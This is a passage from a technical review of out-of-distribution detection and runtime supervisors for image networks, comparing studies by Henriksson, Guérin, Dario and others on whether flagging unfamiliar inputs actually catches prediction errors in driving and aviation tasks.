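Without a supervisor, the network was wrong on 54% of the mix, because the framework counts every outlier as an error. To bring the error rate back to the original 8.1%, the supervisor could accept only 22.6% of the images. A perfect supervisor would have accepted every inlier and no outliers, or 50% of the images. The accepted images included about 4,160 correct predictions, fewer than half of the network's 9,190. Rejecting images at random would have left the error rate at 54%, so the supervisor did limit errors in the most modest sense of the hypothesis.

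Any threshold that excluded every outlier also excluded all the other images, so some outliers were among the images with the lowest anomaly scores. The choice of data may partly explain this. Some of the animals and vehicles in Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes also occur in CIFAR-10, so a confident prediction on a picture of one of them could have been right.

### An autoencoder in simulated fog

The second demonstration used a variational autoencoder, which Henriksson and colleagues trained on about 8,000 simulated pictures of a sunny motorway. They tested it on 787 new sunny pictures, the same pictures with fog added, and 488 pictures of city streets. The AUROC was 1 for both the fog and the city, but the city was the harder case because its scores were closer to those for the sunny motorway.

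This result doesn't measure how well the supervisor prevents prediction errors, because the experiment had no classifier. The autoencoder only turned pictures into scores. Suppose someone had added a classifier that labelled 90% of the 787 foggy pictures correctly. A supervisor that rejected all of them would have prevented about 79 errors but discarded about 708 correct predictions. If the classifier had mislabelled every foggy picture, the same supervisor would have prevented 787 errors without discarding any correct predictions, and the AUROC would still have been 1.

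For this reason, Henriksson and colleagues did not report how much coverage would remain at the original accuracy. They reported the coverage with every outlier excluded, which is just the share of sunny pictures in each mix (50% for fog and 62% for the city).

### Changing the network and the outliers

In their follow-up, Henriksson and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10: VGG16, DenseNet-121 and two depths of Wide ResNet, WRN-28-10 and WRN-40-10. They saved each network after every tenth pass through the training data and also kept its best version, which gave 21 checkpoints per network. They tested each checkpoint with each of three supervisors (the softmax score, ODIN and OpenMax) on each of three outlier sets (Tiny ImageNet, the house numbers in SVHN, and random noise), for a total of 756 combinations.

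The table gives the AUROC for the most accurate version of each network, in the order ODIN / OpenMax / softmax.

| Network | Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.87 / 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.97 / 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.99 |
| VGG16 | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.85 / 0.89 | 0.06 / 0.06 / 0.33 |
| WRN-28-10 | 0.89 / 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.84 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 0.98 |
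| WRN-40-10 | 0.88 / 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.88 / 0.84 |

The results are similar on Tiny ImageNet but vary much more in the other two columns. With ODIN, WRN-28-10 separated noise almost perfectly but had the lowest score of the four networks on house numbers. The more elaborate supervisors did not reliably beat softmax. Across the twelve pairings of a network with an outlier set, ODIN beat it in six and OpenMax in only one. Henriksson and colleagues explained that OpenMax's designers had optimised it for a single decision, whereas this test varied the threshold over the whole range of scores.

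#### Why noise looked familiar to VGG16

VGG16 with ODIN had an AUROC of 0.055 on noise, far worse than guessing. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC on noise to 0.945 but lower the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet from 0.86 to 0.14. A designer without examples of the outliers could not know which sign to use.

Henriksson and colleagues attributed this to the noise stimulating the network more strongly than the training pictures did, which made its outputs look like those for very typical inliers. They also blamed overfitting, in which a network fits its training images ever more closely without learning anything that helps on new ones. VGG16 did not have the problem while its accuracy was between 85% and 92%, but later, more accurate versions did. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because all four networks overfitted at about the same stage of training, yet the best versions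 of the other three still had AUROCs of at least 0.84 on noise.

#### Accuracy and chance

On Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC rose roughly linearly with the network's accuracy. On house numbers, only the worst results improved steadily as accuracy rose. On noise, there was no clear pattern. Henriksson and colleagues suggested that generating new noise for each experiment might explain this. That seems unlikely because, with 10,000 images in each group, the sampling error of an AUROC is about 0.005 at most, far too small to explain the differences in the table.

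Even among network versions whose accuracies differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the AUROC varied by up to 0.10 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.20 on house numbers. These ranges pool different networks and supervisors, so some variation is expected. Poor settings could also explain some of it for ODIN and OpenMax, although the group had searched for the settings with the best average AUROC. But the variation also appeared with softmax, which has no settings. Nothing in the training results showed which versions would work well with a supervisor.

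This matters because carmakers update their networks. An update could make the supervisor much worse without changing the network's accuracy, so the usual accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

Coverage was even less predictable from the AUROC. For VGG16 with softmax on Tiny ImageNet, coverage at the original accuracy was 22.6% in the first study and 41.2% in the follow-up, although the AUROCs were almost the same (0.857 and 0.849). The comparison is rough, because some of the follow-up's coverage figures can't be right as described. If half the images are outliers and every outlier counts as an error, coverage at the original accuracy cannot exceed 50%, but the paper reports values up to 52.9%.

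### Tests on real roads

Henriksson's doctoral thesis moved on from small photographs to pictures from real cars. The main test, reported in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024), used three networks for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. The networks' developers had trained them on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mostly from German cities.

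For each pixel, the supervisor computed the Mahalanobis distance between the network's 19 class probabilities and those of correctly classified training pixels from the predicted class. It used these probabilities rather than the network's inner features. Pixels beyond a chosen distance got no prediction.

Risk was 1 minus the intersection over union, the area where the prediction and the correct label agree divided by the area that either covers. Henriksson and colleagues gave an example of a safety requirement, a risk of at most 15% with at least half of the pixels accepted. The ranges in the table cover the three networks. Each dataset has its own AUROC, which evidently measures how well the supervisor separates correct pixels from wrong ones.

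| Test pictures | Risk without a supervisor | AUROC | Coverage at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 18–20% | 0.88–0.89 | 98–99% |
| KITTI-360 (validation part), Karlsruhe | 25–29% | 0.72–0.79 | 46–93% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 31–47% | 0.61–0.69 | 0.01–43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 43–53% | 0.61–0.73 | under 1% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 43–58% | 0.54–0.69 | under 1% |

The supervisor worked best where the networks made the fewest errors and it was therefore least needed. On new cities in Cityscapes, it had to reject only 1–2% of the pixels to meet the target. As the networks made more errors, the distance became worse at telling wrong pixels from correct ones, and on the American and Israeli roads the supervisor could accept almost no pixels at 15% risk.

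The supervisor still had some effect there. On BDD100K, the best network had a risk of 28.6% when the supervisor accepted half of the pixels, compared with about 43% without a supervisor. But for PSPNet, the network with the best results on Cityscapes, the risk rose on several datasets as the supervisor got stricter, because the supervisor rejected correct pixels before wrong ones. In those cases, even the modest reading of the hypothesis did not hold.

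Some of the measured errors may come from differences between the datasets rather than from the networks. A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does, and some of the cameras in BDD100K don't face straight ahead. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledged that such differences made the comparison unfair. But their method also favoured the supervisor, because they set the range of thresholds separately for each image, from the smallest to the largest distance in it. They said this would be infeasible in a moving car.

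In the thesis, Henriksson concluded that the methods did not always transfer from small images to realistic ones and often needed significant tuning. Any tuning also has to be repeated for each new version of the network. Henriksson thought there were too few experiments to support a general conclusion.

### Near and far outliers in 2026

Researchers now compare detectors on OpenOOD, a benchmark with fixed datasets. It separates *near* outliers, which resemble the training classes, from *far* outliers, which are meant to differ more obviously. For networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, which contain photographs of other classes, and the far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the near sets are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far sets include handwritten digits and house numbers.

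In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) tested eleven detectors on eleven ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 networks. The table gives the average AUROC for some of them. Mahalanobis++ is the Mahalanobis distance computed after scaling each feature vector to length 1. VarRatio, Lee and Kang's own score, is the logarithm of the distance to the nearest class divided by the variance of the distances to all classes. An input close to one class and far from most others therefore gets a low score.

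| Detector | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Energy | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| ReAct | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| VarRatio | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Newer detectors have improved most on far outliers. On the near outliers for CIFAR-100, the best of the eleven detectors was less than 0.01 better than softmax, which dates from 2016. Even detectors with good scores miss many outliers. With a threshold that accepts 95% of inliers, VarRatio missed 29% of the far outliers and 60% of the near ones on ImageNet. The figures for ReAct and nearest neighbours are somewhat inflated, because Lee and Kang chose those detectors' settings using the test outliers.

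On CIFAR-10, which is easier, *AOE* (2026) reports that plain softmax achieves AUROCs of 0.88 for near outliers and 0.91 for far ones. The AUROC for near outliers is close to what Henriksson's group had measured on Tiny ImageNet.

The averages hide large differences between networks. Across the eleven ImageNet networks, the energy score's AUROC ranged from 0.525, barely better than guessing, to 0.904. Results also depend on the type of outlier. On ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, nearest neighbours did worse than softmax on near outliers (0.71 against 0.76) but better on far ones (0.90 against 0.85). On the same type of network, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an AUROC for the original Mahalanobis distance of 0.90 on Textures but only 0.64 on iNaturalist, although both count as far outliers. Mondal and colleagues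 found that even the ranking of detectors can change with the outliers that designers use to tune them.

#### Better networks, harder outliers

Detectors miss far fewer outliers when they are combined with stronger networks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) combined 21 detectors with eight ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the share of outliers missed when the detector accepts 95% of inliers, using the best of the 21 detectors for each entry. EVA02-L was the most accurate of the eight classifiers and ResNet-50 the least.

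| Outliers | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants (far) | 31% | 1% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 45% | 6% |
| Textures (far) | 34% | 21% |
| NINCO (near) | 59% | 17% |
| SSB-hard (near) | 73% | 33% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80% | 65% |

Ranking the eight classifiers by accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by average miss rate on 14 outlier sets. This fits the link with accuracy that Henriksson's group found on Tiny ImageNet. But the classifiers also differ in their training data. EVA02-L had already trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection with many more classes, so some of the "unknown" objects may not have been new to it. The figures are also a best case, because a designer has to choose one detector before knowing which outliers will turn up.

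The last row of the table gives results for a new test set, 655 images that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected from ImageNet's validation set. Each image carried an ImageNet label but showed something else. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labelled "electric ray". Every combination of classifier and detector missed at least 64% of these images. In other benchmarks the outliers come from different sources than the inliers, so a detector may partly be picking up differences in photographic style, a clue that is missing here. But these images had also fooled human labellers, so they may be harder, and the experiment does not separate these two explanations for the high miss rate.

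Errors in the benchmarks can also make detectors look worse than they are. Many popular outlier sets contain some objects from the known classes, as the Tiny ImageNet pictures did in the 2019 study. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used cleaned samples of eleven such sets, EVA02-L's average miss rate fell from 22.6% to 12.2%.

### Detectors that use language

Some recent detectors use vision-language models, which learn from images with captions and can measure how well a picture matches a phrase. To classify a picture, the model compares it with the names of the known classes. One detector, NegLabel, adds a long list of "negative" names for other things. It gives a picture a high anomaly score if the picture matches the negative names better than the class names.

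*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a detector of this kind, which still did worse on near outliers than on far ones. With ImageNet as the inliers, its AUROC was 0.97 on Textures but 0.84 on NINCO, where it missed 61% of the outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the inliers, its AUROC was almost exactly 1 on handwritten digits and 0.84 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is better than any of the CIFAR-100 averages for near outliers in Lee and Kang's comparison, although those averages also include Tiny ImageNet.

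The choice of negative names largely determines which outliers the detector catches. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested NegLabel with eight vision-language models. They first used names from WordNet, a large database of English words, chosen to be unlike the ImageNet classes. With these names, NegLabel missed 1% of the iNaturalist plants but 75% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images. They then asked GPT-5.4 for close relatives of each ImageNet class and used those names instead. The miss rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k fell to 59%, but the rate on plants rose to 40%. With the two lists combined, NegLabel missed 5% of the plants and 59% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images. The lowest single miss rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 51%.

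These detectors also use information from outside the network's own training set, so they go beyond the original hypothesis. A vision-language model draws on a much larger collection of images and text, and the list of negative names adds a guess about what the outliers will be. When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the correct names of the objects in Fi-ImageNet-1k, the average miss rate fell to 14%, but a designer would rarely have such a list in advance.

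## Does spotting an unfamiliar input mean spotting an error?

Most of the benchmark results above measure how well a supervisor separates outliers from inliers. A supervisor in a car needs to stop wrong predictions, and Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should test for this directly. They call the inputs that a network classifies correctly its model scope. An ideal supervisor accepts every input in this scope and rejects all others. OOD detection uses the training distribution in place of the scope. It assumes that a network classifies inputs correctly if they resemble its training data and incorrectly otherwise.

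The assumption can fail in both directions. A supervisor that looks for outliers can reject a picture of a lorry in fog that the network classified correctly, and accept one of a half-hidden lorry in sunshine that the network misclassified. The scope is also specific to one network. When a carmaker retrains that network, some pictures enter the scope and others leave it, but the outliers in the test set stay the same.

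### Where outliers begin

Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in three steps and tested a ResNet-34, a standard image network, on them. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. No step marks the point where the photographs become outliers. A tester who draws the line at the first step requires the supervisor to reject photographs that the network classifies correctly about 80% of the time. But there is a definite answer to whether the network classified a particular labelled photograph correctly.

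Researchers usually label the ordinary test set as inliers and some other collection as outliers. Even treating the test set as inliers is a convention. Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new images almost never lie within the region spanned by blends of the training images, so on a strict view only the training images themselves are inliers. One could instead call a set of images outliers when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. That definition is precise, but it applies only to whole sets, so a supervisor can't use it to decide what to do with a single image.

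It can also be unclear whether an input is novel. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, collected 31,807 photographs from 637 classes outside the 1,000 that ImageNet classifiers learn. They spent 20 hours choosing the classes by hand, partly because pairs such as "violin" and "viola" are almost impossible to tell apart in photographs. They also point out that a network trained to separate dogs from vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat could then count as either a new class or an unusual example of a known one.

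Whether a prediction is right also depends on human decisions, though less often. For example, someone has to decide whether a photograph that is almost entirely white still shows a dog.

### What a perfect outlier detector would miss

Suppose a supervisor could tell outliers from inliers perfectly. A test uses 10,000 inliers, which the network classifies with 93.7% accuracy, and 10,000 outliers, which are either objects from new classes or photographs brightened by the first step.

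| | New classes | Brightened photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on inliers | 630 | 630 |
| Errors on outliers | 10,000 | 1,960 |
| Errors the supervisor catches | 10,000 of 10,630 (94%) | 1,960 of 2,590 (76%) |
| Correct predictions it discards | 0 | 8,040 |

The AUROC for finding outliers is 1 in both columns. With the brightened photographs, the supervisor reduces the error rate among accepted predictions from 13% to 6.3%, but it discards about four correct predictions for every error it catches. Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, warn that needless rejections also cause problems. Overcautious medical monitors have caused alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to warnings, and a vehicle without a human on board may have nobody to take over. Lin and Lee would rather monitor whether the vehicle is about to break a safety rule, since a distribution shift often does no harm.

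The 94% for new classes also depends on how common outliers are. If one input in ten is an outlier, a test of 10,000 inputs contains 1,000 errors on outliers and 567 on inliers, so the perfect detector catches 64% of the errors. If one in a hundred is an outlier, it catches about 14%. Most driving is through ordinary scenes, so errors on inliers could easily outnumber errors on outliers.

Guérin and colleagues measured this gap with real networks. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers in SVHN as inliers and paired each with nine outlier sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained test images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network fail. They tested all 27 pairs on two architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, for a total of 54 scenarios.

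The group knew which images were outliers, so they could simulate a perfect outlier detector and count how many of the network's errors it would have rejected. Across the 18 scenarios with new classes, it rejected a median of less than 93% of the errors. It missed more errors under covariate shifts and attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions. These figures are an upper limit for outlier detection on these mixtures, and a real detector would also confuse some outliers with inliers.

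### Different tasks, different winners

Guérin and colleagues tested six supervisors on detecting outliers and on detecting errors. The six were the softmax score, energy, ReAct combined with each of these, the Mahalanobis distance and the boxes of Henzinger's group. The supervisors ranked differently on the two tasks, which weakens the case for using outlier detection as a stand-in for error detection. The boxes caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching outliers. Guérin's group set the thresholds of the other five using the test labels, so the comparison shows those five at their best settings.

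Yang and colleagues found that the rankings can differ because a score that is better at finding new classes can be worse at finding errors. They compared softmax with Max-Logit, which uses the largest raw logit, and averaged the results over 13 ImageNet networks. On a mix of ordinary ImageNet pictures and their new classes, Max-Logit was slightly better at finding the new classes (AUROC 0.805 against 0.798), but softmax was better at finding errors (0.869 against 0.841).

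Every new-class picture is also an error, and the two scores ranked these pictures almost identically. The difference in results came from ordinary ImageNet pictures that the networks had misclassified. Max-Logit gave these pictures lower anomaly scores. A test of outlier detection counts them as inliers, so a supervisor does better on it by accepting them. Max-Logit therefore gained its small lead by accepting more wrong predictions. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) criticises the same feature of the standard test.

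Supervisors' scores can also shift sharply after changes to the input that don't affect the prediction. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which the network still classified correctly with 98% confidence. ReAct scored the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new-class pictures before the zoom, but only 61% afterwards. The problem also appeared across ImageNet-R, a dataset that shows known classes as paintings, cartoons and other renditions. When the group mixed these with photographs of new classes, energy had an AUROC of 0.389 for finding the new classes, which means it usually scored a rendition of a known class as less familiar than a photograph of a new one.

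*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* makes a broader comparison and shows where each kind of score does well. Its metric is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of coverage. The figures below are for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, with CIFAR-100 as the inliers. The test on new classes left out errors on inliers to keep them from distorting the result.

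| Shift | Softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes, new subclasses | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Known classes, corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |

The Mahalanobis distance was better when the classes were new but worse otherwise. No method in the study beat softmax across the whole range of shifts.

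That was still true of the standard outlier detectors in October 2026. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested 19 existing scores on ImageNet networks under 77 covariate shifts, from noise and blur to unusually difficult natural photographs. The table gives the average AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
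| Softmax | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| ReAct | 0.771 | 0.790 | 0.664 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.456 | 0.802 | 0.786 |
| Canary | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Mahalanobis++ was among the better detectors of outliers in Lee and Kang's comparison, but here, on ViT-B/16, it was worse than guessing. Shin and Kim's own score, Canary, combines softmax with a distance to correctly classified training images of the predicted class. They chose its settings using only inliers. Canary matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 tests on five networks, but the gains were small, as the table shows. Softmax, the score from 2016, is therefore still close to the best available for covariate shift.

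According to *OODBench* (2026), OOD research has gradually moved in the same direction, from finding new classes to finding misclassified inputs.

### Reasons to keep outlier detection

Testing error detection requires the correct label for every picture. Guérin and colleagues consider this easy, since the usual test sets have labels. But those sets contain only the conditions that someone thought of collecting. If engineers use a test car to collect a week of unlabelled footage from an unfamiliar region, they can measure how much of it the supervisor flags as unfamiliar, but not how many errors it catches. Pictures of new classes are an exception. They don't need labels, because any prediction on them is wrong.

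A correct prediction on a strange input may also be luck. At the strongest brightening, the network was right 37.9% of the time, while blind guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. Some of its correct answers were probably guesses that would change with a slightly different picture. An error-detection test counts these lucky guesses as predictions the supervisor should have accepted. A safety engineer might prefer to reject them. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) allows for that choice by describing the inputs to detect as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

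When the unfamiliar inputs are unknown objects, detecting outliers is nearly the same task as detecting errors, because a perfect outlier detector misses only the errors on familiar inputs. A designer who mainly expects unknown objects could therefore keep an outlier detector and add a second check for those errors.

There is a mathematical argument for using both. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, asked what the best possible supervisor would do if its designer knew the distributions of inliers and outliers exactly. Suppose that an error costs 1, any prediction on an outlier also costs 1, rejecting an inlier costs c, and rejecting an outlier costs nothing. The best supervisor then accepts an input x when

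r(x) + π/(1 − π) · g(x) < c

Here r(x) is the chance that the network is wrong if x is an inlier, g(x) is how many times more likely x is among outliers than among inliers, and π is the share of inputs in operation that are outliers. The first term is a score for errors, and the second is a score for outliers.

With c = 0.2 and π = 0.1, the factor π/(1 − π) is about 0.11. A picture with r = 0.05 and g = 1 scores 0.16, so the supervisor accepts it. A picture with the same r but g = 2 scores 0.27, so the supervisor rejects it. If only 1% of inputs are outliers, the second picture scores 0.07 and the supervisor accepts it.

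Franc and colleagues also tried the rule on synthetic data, where the supervisor had to accept at least 70% of inliers and at most 20% of outliers. An error score alone couldn't meet both limits. An outlier score alone could, with an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted inliers, and combining the two scores lowered that rate to 13.3%.

The theorem describes the target but gives no way to reach it, because a designer doesn't know g or π before the car encounters outliers. Like Henriksson's 2019 framework, it also counts every prediction on an outlier as an error. That suits novel objects better than fog, where the network may still identify a familiar object correctly.

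A designer can approximate the rule with two scores. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, gave each score its own threshold and accepted a prediction only if it passed both. On an ImageNet network, adding the Mahalanobis distance to the softmax score lowered the average error rate from 9.8% to 7.7% when the test included far outliers, and from 24.1% to 22.6% when it included near ones. These figures use the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage, chosen with the test labels, so adding a second score cannot raise them.

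A stricter test in the same paper fixed the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the outliers, then switched to handwritten digits. The pair still did slightly better than either score alone. Its F1, which balances wrongly accepted inputs against lost correct predictions, was 26.0 out of 100, compared with 24.9 for the better single score.

### Three supervisors on a landing approach

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared the approaches on an aviation task in which a network finds the runway in images taken during landing. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. A prediction counted as correct only if its box overlapped closely enough with the true one.

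They put three supervisors in series:

1. The first checks the permitted operating conditions. It uses the aircraft's position and attitude to decide whether the aircraft is inside a defined landing cone, for instance no more than 3 nautical miles out and with a roll of at most 10 degrees.
2. The second looks for outliers. It measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any value is extreme compared with the training images.
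3. The third looks for errors. It draws boxes around the logits of correct training detections, much as Henzinger's group did, and rejects predictions that fall outside them.

Dario and colleagues use slightly different labels from those used so far. They count any supervisor that reads the network's internal values or output as an error detector, including many designed to find outliers. They judged all three by the errors each caught, using metrics from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). The first three columns below are shares of all test images, and the last is calculated from them.

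| Supervisor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct predictions rejected | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Outliers | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Errors | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Conditions and outliers | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the supervisors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of the images to do so. The error rate fell only from 20.2% on all the images to 17.7% on the accepted ones. On these ordinary images, the outlier supervisor was barely better than rejecting the same number at random. The error supervisor was more selective, and about 38% of the predictions it rejected were wrong.

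Dario and colleagues take the nearly additive gains as a sign that the supervisors complement each other, but the evidence for this is weak for the first two. If each had rejected the same share of images but chosen them at random, independently of the other, the pair would have caught errors on 7.2% of the images. They actually caught errors on 7.4%.

The third column is also a little unfair to the conditions supervisor, because the metric counts every correct prediction on images from outside the permitted conditions as a loss. Dario and colleagues hold that the network should never receive such images, even if it would get them right.

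In a second experiment, they corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. This did not change the aircraft's recorded position, so only the outlier and error supervisors could react. Four of the 15 results show the range, again as shares of all images.

| Corruption | Wrong without a supervisor | Outlier supervisor: errors caught / correct rejected | Error supervisor: errors caught / correct rejected |
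|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, light | 24.2% | 8.9% / 31.1% | 5.0% / 7.6% |
| Fog, dense | 29.3% | 28.1% / 66.6% | 8.0% / 9.0% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% / 13.4% | 6.2% / 10.8% |
| Noise, medium | 60.0% | 60.0% / 40.0% | 3.7% / 14.6% |

The outlier supervisor rejected every image in five of the 15 cases. One was medium noise, where this is defensible because the network was wrong 60% of the time. In dense fog, however, the network was right on about 71% of the images, and the supervisor still rejected almost all of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruptions are rare, but they conclude that, overall, the supervisors reject too much for use in safety-critical systems. Medium-strength frosted blur, by contrast, nearly doubled the network's error rate, yet the supervisor rejected no more images than it had without corruption, presumably because the blur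 barely changed the four properties the supervisor measures.

In each of the 15 cases, the error supervisor missed most of the errors. In medium noise it did worse than random rejection. Four out of five predictions it rejected were correct, so the error rate among those it accepted rose from 60% to 69%. Dario and colleagues say it is weak on corrupted images because it relies on the network's own values, which the corruption also disturbs.

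## Do a network's features contain the needed information?

A supervisor that reads a network's features can use only the information that training has left in them. In *Position*, a position paper published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, Li and colleagues argue that this is often too little to recognise outliers. They reason that because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes, a better formula for the anomaly score cannot make up for the missing information.

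### What training leaves out

The network that Li and colleagues trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of its test images correctly. But training had never required it to tell cats from dogs, and when they used the Mahalanobis distance to separate dogs from the three known classes, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Training can discard information about conditions in the same way. In the motorway example, every training picture shows sunshine, so the weather doesn't help the network tell a car from a lorry. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, using networks whose training images all came from one kind of source, such as satellites or microscopes. Their ResNet-50 networks had 2,048 features, but in six of the eight datasets these features varied in only about as many independent directions as there were classes.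 They proved that distance and logit scores can hardly separate inliers from outliers when the two look alike in these few directions and have only tiny values in all the others.

The tiny values in the suppressed directions can still be useful. In 38 of 40 tests, they were larger on average for outliers than for inliers, and Yang, Kar and colleagues do not rule out a score that could exploit the difference. They trained the classifiers to reproduce some features of DINOv2, an image network trained without labels on a large and varied collection. This lowered the FPR95 for images from other sources by about 12 percentage points with the Mahalanobis distance and 13 with nearest neighbours. DINOv2's own features were not enough, giving an FPR95 of 1% for images from other sources but 81% for new classes from the same source. Training classifiers to reproduce DINOv2's features also goes beyond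 the 2019 hypothesis, because it adds knowledge from outside the classifier's training set.

### The oracle test

Li and colleagues tested how well a network's features could distinguish inliers from outliers at best. They collected last-layer features for both groups from four ImageNet networks (two ResNets and two vision transformers). They then trained a linear classifier on labelled features to tell the groups apart and measured its AUROC on inliers and outliers it had not seen. They called this classifier an oracle because a real designer has no labelled examples of the outliers to come. The outliers came from Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, the hand-picked set of new classes described earlier.

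On the harder sets, even the oracle could not separate the groups cleanly. If the oracle's AUROC is 0.90, for example, Li and colleagues call the remaining 0.10 irreducible error, meaning no supervisor using those features could remove it.

Such errors can exist. If a dog and a cat produce identical features, every score computed from those features is identical too. But a linear classifier's failure doesn't show that this has happened. A linear classifier adds up the features, each multiplied by a fixed weight, so it works only when outliers lie mostly to one side of the inliers. Suppose a feature stays close to 0 for inliers, while half the outliers have values near −5 and the other half near 5. A linear score ranks half the outliers above all the inliers and the other half below them, for an AUROC of 0.5. The Mahalanobis distance separates the groups perfectly because it squares each value's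 deviation from the inlier mean.

Apart from sampling error, the oracle's AUROC is therefore a lower limit on how well a detector could do with these features, so "irreducible" is too strong a word for the remaining error. A non-linear detector might remove some of it. A linear classifier that combines hundreds of features may come close to the true limit, but the test does not establish that. The dog experiment leaves a similar doubt, because 0.537 comes from one particular score and the picture in which dogs and cats overlap shows only two dimensions of the features.

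#### Earlier layers

The limit also applies only to the layer that the oracle reads. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) looked for outliers using the earlier layers of several kinds of image network. A single earlier layer rarely did better than the last one, but averaging the scores from several layers helped some networks a lot. For one version of CLIP, a vision-language model, this reduced the average share of outliers missed across four outlier sets from 42% to 31%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of inliers. On one of those sets, however, the share missed rose from 37% to 46%. Combining layers changed little for vision transformers trained as ordinary classifiers, like two of the networks in the oracle test.

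Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also improved detection with earlier layers, but they first shaped those layers by adding a term to the training loss. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports a similar benefit for classifying inputs correctly after a shift. Across six datasets, classifiers that read the best intermediate layer were generally more accurate than those that read the last layer. The last layer can therefore lack useful information that the network computed earlier.

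### Finding the right directions

Even when the features separate outliers from inliers, a supervisor may not be able to tell which features matter. Suppose a network has 512 features that vary independently among inliers, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Outliers differ only in the first feature, where their mean is 3. With that feature alone, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 0.97. With all 512, the AUROC drops to about 0.58 because the other 511 features add noise. The shift raises the squared distance by 9 on average, while among inliers that distance averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32.

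A designer who kept only the first feature would detect these outliers very well. But if the next group of outliers differed only on the second feature, the AUROC would be 0.5.

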